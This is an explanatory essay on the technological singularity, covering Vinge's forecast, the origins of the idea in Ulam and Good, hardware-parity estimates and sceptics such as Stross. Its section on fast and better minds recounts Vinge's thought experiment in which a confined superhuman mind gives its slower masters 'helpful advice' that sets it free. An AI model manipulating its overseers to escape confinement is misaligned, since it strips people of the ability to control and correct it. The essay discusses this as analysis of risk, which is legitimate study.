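# The technological singularity in science fiction and as a forecast

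## What the technological singularity is and where the idea came from

The technological singularity, or "the singularity" for short, is the point after which minds more intelligent than humans drive progress and people can no longer foresee or follow its course. The American novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge claimed that people would soon create such minds, and that nobody living before that event could foresee or understand what came after it. He allowed that these minds could be computers, computer networks that become intelligent along with their users, or people made far more intelligent by biology or close contact with machines.

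Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time. His novels *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky* each won a Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. He died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*.

Vinge's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on it from writers and researchers, and in his replies Vinge reduced it to two statements. The first is that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that once such intelligence exists, progress will be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He wavered over how strong to make the second statement. In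 1995 he told Wired that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", in an interview excerpted in a collection of predictions by Elon University. By 1998 he defended the mild version as credible and called the strong one an intuition.

### Three ideas that share the name

Other people have used the word in many other ways. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings, including the moment when progress starts to slow down. Most usage falls into three groups, though, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people mash them into "Singularity paste". Separating them matters because evidence for one may give no support to another.

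An intelligence explosion is a mechanism in which a machine able to design better machines builds one, the new machine designs a better one still, and a rapid series of ever more capable machines follows. The mechanism needs one sufficiently able machine to start it, but it doesn't require a rising historical trend or imply that humans will be unable to understand the results. An economist could therefore expect an intelligence explosion while thinking that ordinary technical progress has been slowing for decades and that superintelligent machines would trade and compete in ways her textbooks describe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took part of this position in the 1998 exchange, where he argued against Vinge that humans could understand superhuman minds.

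Accelerating change is the broader claim that technical progress speeds up over history, whether or not superhuman minds ever arise. Yudkowsky's version is that technology feeds on itself, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. He says people wrongly expect about as much change ahead as they have seen in their own lifetimes. A stronger version adds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict when a given technology will arrive. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore supplied the most famous of these curves when he observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, but Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* lists him among the people who dispute that a singularity is plausible.

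Yudkowsky illustrates the limit to prediction with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least that intelligent yourself. This argument doesn't depend on accelerating progress or an intelligence explosion. Even if only one such mind were ever built, after three centuries of slow and steady work, and it could not improve itself, its inventions would by this argument still be impossible to foresee.

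The three ideas are compatible in their mild forms, since faster technology brings smarter minds sooner, and smarter minds would make technology faster and stranger. Yudkowsky points out that the strong forms contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might describe 2099 by extending the curve of computer hardware past the arrival of superhuman minds. Under the strong limit to prediction, nobody could make that forecast, and it assumes a pace of progress that would no longer hold after an intelligence explosion.

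Careful writers still disagree about what "singularity" means. Yudkowsky uses it for the limit to prediction because, he says, this was Vinge's original meaning. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), treats the intelligence explosion as the core sense. He sets aside a looser sense, in which rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Vinge himself used the word to mean both the arrival of greater-than-human minds and the loss of foresight. He regarded a near-vertical rise in the rate of progress as "just a plausible side effect".

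### From an obituary to a bestseller

The mechanism is older than the name. Chalmers finds a forerunner in John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution". The mathematician Alan Turing expected something similar in 1951, writing that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The word comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and modern computing and died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) gave the idea only one sentence in *John von Neumann*. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which made it look as though humanity was nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

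Later writers usually credit von Neumann with the term, and he may have used it, but Ulam leaves open which of the two men chose the word. He puts quotation marks around von Neumann's worry that humanity may lose its curiosity about science, but not around the next sentence, which mentions the singularity. The passage also doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann was working on the theory of automata at the end of his life.

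The machines arrived with the statistician I. J. Good. He had described the mechanism in 1959, by Muehlhauser's account, and he gave it its lasting form in a paper of 1965. There he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument follows almost directly from the definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. People designed this machine; the machine can outdo people at design; so, as Chalmers spells out the step, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same goes for each successor. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. (How large each improvement would be, and how long it would take, the definition does not settle.)

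The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often drop. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. Good guessed that it would run on vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to predict the design of later machines because ultraintelligent machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge later built his case around this difficulty of predicting what such machines would do.

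Vinge first approached the subject through fiction. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) lists his own story "Bookworm, Run!", published in 1966, in which an experiment raises a chimpanzee to human intelligence. He told the magazine Locus in 2001 that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that once a machine equalled a human mind, things would very soon be different and in some sense unknowable, because people would no longer supply the creative impetus.

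Vinge published this idea in January 1983, in a 900-word opinion piece for the magazine Omni. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the central passage as the earliest use its contributors have found. Vinge wrote that human history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Much of the passage complains about the problem this created for science-fiction writers. He thought the prospect already haunted a number of them, because it ruled out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

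The meaning began to change almost at once. In 1989 a story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine Analog explained the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. The story credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as though to two people, but its explanation involves only accelerating change and no superhuman mind.

Vinge gave the full statement of the idea in March 1993, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued, largely from the trend in computer hardware, that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Vinge had by then found Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, and he thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

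Vinge insisted on distinguishing these two kinds of very fast progress because human ability limits progress as long as people do the inventing. In the 1998 replies he agreed with Bostrom that even nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule, would not produce a singularity by itself. Tools and design problems would grow too complex for their human designers, and progress would level off into the comfortable "golden age" that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. On Vinge's account, only a greater-than-human mind removes this limit, and the same mind makes later events impossible for people to foresee. Von Neumann's version, at least as Ulam reports it, explains both the runaway progress and the loss of foresight by acceleration alone.

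The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which returned the emphasis to accelerating change. He had already formulated a "law of accelerating returns", which Sandberg summarises. Each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technical, creates the tools for the next, so progress compounds. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, and the rate of growth itself increases. When one method reaches its limit, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, another replaces it and the curve continues. Kurzweil used these curves to make forecasts, although Vinge had used the word for the point where forecasting fails. Kurzweil's popular version prevailed. A 2011 New Yorker passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, credits him with the term and explains it as the moment when artificial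 intelligence equals or overtakes humankind. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* had already mocked the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", a line that the SF Encyclopedia repeats.

### Where the model stops working

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function stops behaving as regularly as it does elsewhere. The standard example is 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches zero and has no value at zero. A function can also have a singularity where it stays finite. The absolute value of x is zero at x = 0, but its V-shaped graph has no slope there because it turns a corner. Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity," also has a technical sense. Near such a point, a function approaches no limit, not even an infinite one, and comes as close as you like to every possible value. It is unclear whether Ulam meant this or used "essential" only for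 emphasis.

The best-known singularity in physics is at the centre of a black hole. Einstein's general theory of relativity describes the surroundings very well, but at the centre its equations yield infinite density. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory doesn't apply there and that a better theory, not yet found, would give a finite answer.

In the 1998 replies, Vinge explained the singularity as "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over. In his 2005 notes he added, drawing on the word's meaning in physics, that the rules change and that what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. The model that fails is the one people use to think about the future, in which humans with human motives and abilities do the inventing. Forecasters can extend that model through printing presses and computers without much trouble,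 but it no longer applies once the inventors aren't human.

Readers were probably bound to misread "singularity" as implying that something becomes infinite. In Wired's 1995 interview *Singular Visionary*, the interviewer described a singularity to Vinge as the point at which a function goes infinite. Vinge conceded in 1998 that this suggestion of infinity was the label's greatest weakness, and one "which I certainly did not mean". Sandberg adds that some readers have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical for this reason. Their objection has some force against growth equations that reach infinity on a definite date, if anyone takes the infinity literally, but it doesn't apply to Vinge's claim, which is about what people can know. His favourite comparison is with the appearance of humans among the animals, when nothing became infinite but a chimpanzee still had no means of anticipating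 cities.

### The Fermi paradox

The singularity is one proposed explanation for the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the many opportunities for civilizations to arise and spread and the absence of any sign of them. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The Galaxy holds more than a hundred billion stars and is over ten billion years old, so civilizations could have arisen in many places long before ours. A ship moving at one per cent of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of its age. Yet astronomers have found no visitors, signals or engineering works among the stars. If civilizations regularly pass through a singularity and become something outsiders cannot recognise, we should expect the sky to look empty, and that emptiness may be a clue to our own future.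 Vinge, who had as much reason as anyone to like this explanation, preferred a grimmer one, writing in 1998 that intelligence as "a self-lethal adaptation" would explain the paradox better.

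## Vinge's argument that it will come soon

Vinge's 1993 paper is a loose essay full of asides, but its argument that the singularity will come soon can be divided into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Computer hardware has improved on a steady curve for decades, and it will keep improving.
2. Given enough hardware, people will produce greater-than-human intelligence by at least one of four routes: computers that are intelligent in their own right, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, or biological improvement of the human brain.
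3. Greater-than-human intelligence will make progress much faster, and that includes progress in making still greater minds.
4. Each advance in automation is worth so much to whoever has it that competition will keep anyone from stopping the process.

Conclusion: people will create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years, and the human era will end shortly afterwards.

Vinge's date rests entirely on the hardware curve and on the claim that minds follow once the hardware is good enough. The rupture he predicts rests on his claim about faster progress, which would be just as strong if the first superhuman mind appeared in 2400. His argument about competition only rules out the possibility that frightened governments delay the singularity.

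A forecast of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely, and Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had already been making it for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), the notes for a talk to AI researchers.

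### What date the hardware gives

Predicting a date from the growth of computer hardware requires a target, usually parity, the point where a computer has as much raw processing power as a human brain. Vinge reported the guesses of participants at an August 1992 workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. A minority put the largest computers within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

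Vinge didn't turn these gaps into dates, but we can if we assume that computing power doubles every 18 months. A gap of n orders of magnitude then takes log₂(10ⁿ) ≈ 3.3n doublings to close, or about 5n years. Three orders of magnitude take 15 years, until about 2007, and ten take 50 years, until about 2042. Each extra factor of ten in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds five years. The dates also depend on the doubling time, as the parity dates below show.

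| Gap in 1992 | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 2012 | 2022 | 2032 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 2025 | 2042 | 2058 |

If computing power doubles every 18 months, the window of 2005 to 2030 rests on the assumptions that 1992 hardware was between 2.6 and 7.6 orders of magnitude short of what a mind requires, and that the mind arrives as soon as the hardware does. That range is wide, but it excludes the more pessimistic guess at the workshop.

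Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimate of the brain's computing power rose about a hundredfold between 1974 and the 1990s. In 1974 he estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared it with switching in computer circuits, and got about a trillion operations a second. In the mid-1980s he calculated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. He scaled that up to the whole brain by the number of neurons and got ten trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion.

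The target rose by two orders of magnitude in about 25 years, which should have pushed his forecast back a decade. Partly by luck, it didn't, because computer prices had meanwhile begun to fall faster. In the 1980s version, a $10,000 computer would reach the brain's power by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s version, a $1,000 computer would reach the higher target by about 2030.

Even 100 trillion instructions a second could be much too low. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, divided the figure among the brain's 100 billion neurons and found that each gets 1,000 instructions a second. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what neurons do in the aggregate. If a machine must copy the neurons one by one, the estimate rises by orders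 of magnitude, and each order of magnitude adds five years to the forecast.

Later work was closer to Moravec's estimate than to the pessimists'. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy and compared four estimation methods. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second are enough to match the brain at its tasks. That is about ten times Moravec's last figure, though the units differ slightly, and the largest computers had already reached that speed by Vinge's 2010 talk.

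Parity in the world's largest computer does not give most AI researchers that much power to work with, though. Moravec remarked in 1998 that nobody would tie up a rare $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of inexpensive natural ones were available, so AI research would have to wait until the power was cheap. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, calculated that the hardware for one brain, on Moravec's estimate, cost about $3 an hour, and that the price had dropped below $100 an hour in about 2009. She reasoned that if Moravec's estimate and her own conversions were right, and if hardware mattered much more than software, then "we would already be in the robot revolution". No such revolution was under way in 2015, so at least one of those assumptions was false.

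### From enough hardware to a mind

Vinge thought that intelligent machines would require more than fast hardware. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and concluded that the machines would arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. He didn't say how much more powerful, which leaves his date uncertain. If researchers need a hundredfold surplus to experiment with, the machines would arrive ten years later. That would be about 2017 on the estimate that hardware had three orders of magnitude to go, well within his window, but about 2037, outside it, if the gap was seven orders.

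Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was already arguing in the early 1970s that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, the hardware curve can't be used to predict a date, because nobody can chart when such breakthroughs will come.

Moravec thought the machines were far too weak, and robotics gave him some evidence. For decades, the computers available to AI researchers ran at about a million instructions a second. They began to improve around 1990 and were a hundred times faster by the middle of the decade, and robots started to succeed at tasks that had seemed impossible, such as driving long distances at speed. So in robotics, at least, ability did follow hardware. But this evidence comes from the very low end of the scale, since Moravec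 himself estimated that a robot vehicle with a billion operations a second had about the brainpower of a guppy.

Vinge came to see this step as the weak one. In 2003 he annotated his essay for a reprint, *Technological singularity*. He wrote that his 1993 list of ways his forecast could fail had missed the strongest argument against it, which is that people might have all the raw computing power they need and still "not be able to organize the parts to behave in a superhuman way". He also proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows only as the logarithm of its hardware's power.

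The law would be enough to prevent a runaway. If E is the effectiveness of the best possible software and H is the power of the hardware, then E = k log H for some constant k. If H doubles every 18 months, E rises by the same fixed amount every 18 months, so progress continues but never accelerates. Going from a million operations a second to a billion raises the base-10 logarithm from 6 to 9, which improves effectiveness by a half. The next thousandfold increase raises the logarithm from 9 to 12, an improvement of only a third, and the one after that brings a quarter.

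There is no evidence that the law is true. Vinge had already suggested it in 1998, when he called it "a bungle" as stated because he had given no hint of how to measure the effectiveness of software. The lack of such a measure also weakens his own case, because his forecast needs both the hardware curve, which is data, and the assumption that useful intelligence keeps pace with it, which is a guess. Yudkowsky went further in 2021. He called this way of dating machine minds "The Trick That Never Works" in the subtitle of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, and he staged an argument with an imaginary Moravec who expects strong AI in about 2010. This is unfair to the real Moravec, who by his own account expected affordable hardware only in 2020 or 2030, but the objection still holds because knowing when the hardware will be affordable is not enough to date the arrival of a machine mind.

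### The easier road

One way around the software problem is what Vinge called intelligence amplification, which means using computers, networks and interfaces to raise human ability instead of building a separate artificial mind. He thought it very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, and that building on human ability ought to be easier than working out what we are and then building machines that are all of that. Intelligence amplification was also already under way without anyone having decided on it, because every improvement in how people find and share information amplifies intelligence a little, though most of the engineers responsible don't think of their work that way.

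His proposals included chess tournaments open to teams of a person and a computer, and office networks designed so that a group works as a "combination organism". He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else did. He believed the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity if their operators had not been able to consult one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Direct links to the brain seemed harder to him. A connection carrying 100 bits a second would already help stroke victims who had no other way to communicate quickly. Tapping the optic nerve might yield a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. He wondered whether the web could grow along with the brain, and suggested experiments on animal embryos.

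It is hard to tell when amplifying human intelligence has made it superhuman. Vinge observed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If so, many academics with workstations already had superhuman intelligence by that measure in 1993, and no rupture followed. Vinge's argument needs amplified people to be so much better at inventing things that progress itself changes, and he gave no threshold for that.

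Still, amplification strengthens his case because it could lead to the singularity even if AI fails. In the 2010 notes, Vinge called the breadth of projects that might lead to the singularity one of the strongest arguments for its likelihood. By then he had added a route called "Digital Gaia", in which every object is filled with networked sensors and processors, and he counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers across all the routes.

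How much it helps to have several routes depends on whether they can fail separately. If each of four routes has a 30 per cent chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together, it is still 30 per cent. Vinge said in 1993 that the first three of his routes depended on better hardware, and he added in 2003 that biological enhancement did too, indirectly. Having several routes therefore protects well against a failure to write the software for an artificial mind, but poorly against a stall in hardware.

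Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be the safe approach, since humans would take part in whatever came next. He ended up unable to say so, because amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly. A creature designed from scratch might be much more benign. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, credited the point to his friend Mike Gannis, who added that if we were going to turn ourselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

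Vinge suggested two remedies in that talk: public research to balance whatever the military does in secret, and benefits spread over as many people as possible. He also thought amplified researchers might be able to keep up with events as the runaway approached. By 2010 he thought the danger depended on how quickly amplification came. Extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but it could also come gradually.

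### Signs along the way

Vinge's forecast had a 25-year window, but he also named symptoms that people could check for before the singularity arrived. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to enter the culture, whereas by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The trouble that science-fiction writers had with the future would spread to other creative work. The singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters". In 1998 he added that the most effective research organisations would no longer be short of scientists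 and engineers.

Vinge also described what would count as evidence against his forecast. If the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designing each new generation of chips would become too complex and nobody would be able to automate the work. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would become conscious. In 2005, two years before he gave a talk on futures without a singularity, Vinge listed further signs: large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's Law, and software would be too poor to support radical hardware research.

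Several of these signs are weak tests of Vinge's forecast. Ideas would travel faster once everyone had the Internet, whether or not superhuman minds followed. Large software projects would fail in either case, as Vinge conceded. A levelling-off in hardware would have badly weakened his forecast, but continued growth only shows that it is still possible.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge preferred a better sign, which was the way people make software. If programmers went on specifying every step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If powerful hardware began to get its results from non-deterministic, biological methods, the singularity was likely on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Today's leading AI systems fit his description well. They are neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of writing out rule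 by rule, and whose abilities they often discover only afterwards by testing. This was not a safe prediction in 1998, when programmers wrote software line by line. It is evidence against the particular failure he feared most, though it doesn't show how far the biological methods go.

### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge also predicted that the change would be a rupture, and he based this on a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which works by testing each variation in the world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would be to us what we are to animals, and developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would likely happen within a century.

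This is an analogy, and Hanson complained in September 1998 that Vinge offered little else. Hanson wrote that most people will grant that almost anything might happen over a billion years, but Vinge proposed to fit it into a few years. He thought it reasonable of Vinge to admit that the transition might be slower, but said this didn't "substitute for an analysis in favor of his radical claim".

Ten years later, in an interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge drew further support from the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within about 20 minutes. He suggested that a superhuman mind with a network to spread through might therefore arise in an afternoon. He called such a sudden transition a "hard takeoff" and found it very scary, but noted that most of his friends thought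 it terribly unlikely. The worm is a poor guide because it was a finished program that only had to copy itself, whereas a mind that improves itself has to invent the next version before it can copy it.

Vinge drew his main distinction between kinds of superhuman mind while discussing whether such minds could be confined. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do and let in only a little data. Within some years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one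 but much faster.

Strong superhumanity is a mind better in kind, not just faster. Vinge asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever give a dog with a greatly sped-up brain an insight that a human could have. At a millionfold speed-up, the thousand years would pass in nine hours, and the dog would have more experience but still a dog's mind. He allowed that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first. He found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but he expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

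The distinction is a problem for his own argument. Better hardware leads most directly to weak superhumanity, since a faster computer runs the same program faster. Weak superhumanity would be enough for a great acceleration. Engineers who thought a million times faster could do centuries of design in a morning, though their physical experiments would take as long as ever. But we might still be able to follow what they did, because they would think as we do. Only strong superhumanity would put events beyond our understanding, and we can't predict when it will arrive from trends in computer prices.

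Vinge tended to pass over this gap. He told Wired in 1995, in the interview that Elon University excerpted, that once machines are as smart as humans it is "only a small leap" to machines smarter than any human. That is easy to accept if he meant faster machines, but if he meant machines better in kind, the dog example counts against him, because speed alone didn't give the dog a better kind of mind. Someone would have to rewire the mind, and Vinge's answer has to be that very fast human-like minds would work out how, as in Good's intelligence explosion. That may be right, but it is a claim about how hard the rewiring is, and the hardware trend has no bearing on it. The futurist Max More accordingly told him in 1998 that human-level AI was fairly plausible and superintelligence much more remote. Vinge replied that most people he met found human-level AI the harder of the two to accept.

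### Why nobody would stop it

Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, it would, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Advances in automation offer such compelling economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He used the same reasoning against safety rules built into machines, such as the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, and competitors would choose the more capable machine.

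In the 2008 interview, Vinge told Orban that suppressing a technology almost never ends it, but confines it to elites or the military and leaves the planning to self-appointed experts. Orban had offered two examples, genetically modified food in Europe and stem-cell research in the United States, where he thought clumsy political intervention had only moved the work to places with less control.

The argument is strongest against a ban on small steps. People would build a superhuman mind through a series of profitable improvements, such as a better search engine and then a better design program, so a legislature would have no obvious point at which to intervene. This is especially true of intelligence amplification, which hardly anyone would recognise as the thing to forbid.

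Vinge's argument from competition is much weaker at its last step. He insisted that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, the competitive advantage would go to the machine, and a government that believed him would have nothing to gain by building it first. Governments would keep racing only if they disbelieved him or feared the other side's machine more than their own. In 1998 he imagined such a race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race shrinks to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this was one of the few developments that might really cause extinction.

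Competition doesn't make a restriction useless, since a ban that only slows the work still delays the singularity. How well a ban could hold depends on how many people can build such a mind and whether they can do it unnoticed, which in turn depends on the price of the hardware. Inspectors could find a machine that needs the largest computer in the world, but not one that fits on a desk. Vinge himself left some room for influence. He wrote that people start the process even if they can't stop it, and that even the largest avalanche begins with something small, although it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

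## The view that it will come late, gradually or never

Vinge himself made one of the best cases for the sceptics. In February 2007 he spoke about a future without a singularity to the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco group that promotes thinking on a scale of thousands of years. Vinge (2007) wrote in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, and nobody can plan for such a future. To tell this audience anything useful about the next ten thousand years, he had to assume that the singularity never comes.

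### Nobody works out the software

Vinge explained the failure by supposing that people never learn to "do the software". He had listed some of the symptoms in 2005, and his 2007 talk linked them as causes and effects. Programmers keep engineering software by hand, and their attempts to exploit faster machines fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Some failures are lethal. Human flight controllers occasionally steer two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point in the sky. Buyers lose interest in hardware that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law ends even though physics would have let it continue. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. Data storage improves for longest because its structures are simple and regular, so people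 have wonderful entertainment and huge databases that they lack the software to exploit. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, still asking where the singularity was.

This is worse for his forecast than a shortage of clever programs alone, because it also undermines the projected improvement in hardware. That improvement continues only while customers buy the new hardware, which they do only while software makes it worth buying.

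Vinge then sketched three ways the following millennia could go. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation under mutually assured destruction, and one "bad afternoon" ends civilization. In "The Golden Age", which he compared to Gunther Stent's, population falls peacefully and everyone becomes well off. The Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk puts that population at about three billion. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilization down and it recovers, and the most useful people are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig out lost tools. Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. He also thought the species would probably become something greater in 20,000 or 50,000 years even without a singularity, so his Golden Age is arguably a story about a very late transition.

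He had not changed his mind about the near future. In his notes he calls the singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome", but the foundation's summary omits "non-catastrophic". Someone who thinks a catastrophe is more likely than a singularity could agree with the notes but not with the summary.

By 2026 the first step in this chain had failed, because engineers train the leading AI systems instead of programming them. Companies are also building data centres rapidly, with no sign of a collapse in demand for hardware. Trained systems may still never become superhuman minds, but ruling that out means giving it a very low probability, which the physicist Michael Nielsen doubts anyone can justify. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he gave a reasonable range of 0.1 to 0.9 for the probability of creating human-level AI, the first step towards superhuman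 minds. That range also excludes near-certainty that it will happen. He would have trouble taking a probability of 0.01 seriously, because it would require a deep understanding of how human thought works and how it compares with computing, which he believes nobody has.

### Nobody wants it, or society forbids it

The British novelist Charles Stross had a different reason for doubt. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross (2011) argued that people would have no use for the kind of machine that could start a sudden runaway, though he admitted that he couldn't prove one impossible. He wrote the piece because readers of his novel *Accelerando* kept taking him for a believer in the singularity.

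Stross's argument starts from Vinge's route to superhuman AI, which goes through human-equivalent AI. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies and lasted because it helped primates survive. Many traits that came with it, such as sleeping for a third of the day, laziness, unstable moods and independent motives, are useless in a machine, or at least to whoever paid for it, so Stross argued that developers would leave them out. He wanted a self-driving car that would not argue with him about the destination. He expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

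Stross also raised an ethical obstacle. If a program is conscious, switching it off may be murder, and breeding thousands of candidate programs to find a conscious one may be worse. Legislators might restrict such work as they restrict research on human embryos. He borrowed a design from the novelist Karl Schroeder that would avoid the problem by attaching the machine's sense of self to the person it serves. The machine would treat that person's needs as its own, and would be extremely unlikely to raise itself to a higher intelligence with different motives.

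One reader answered Stross that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could. Another noticed that Stross had discussed only machines modelled on humans, which seems the more serious objection. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but that machine need not be self-regarding. If Stross's willing servant were good enough at engineering, its owner could ask it for a better servant, and the explosion would go ahead.

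In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an update of a post he first wrote for Stross's blog, the novelist Ramez Naam said that very little work on strong AI was happening because there was a lack of incentives. That is no longer true. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November 2026 that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had announced that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. An executive's statement is decent evidence that rich companies are working towards such a system, though it is weak evidence about when one will exist.

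Stross thought uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, might eventually happen. But he predicted "a holy war to end holy wars" first, because a working upload would undermine belief in an immortal soul. Several readers thought he underestimated how well theology adapts.

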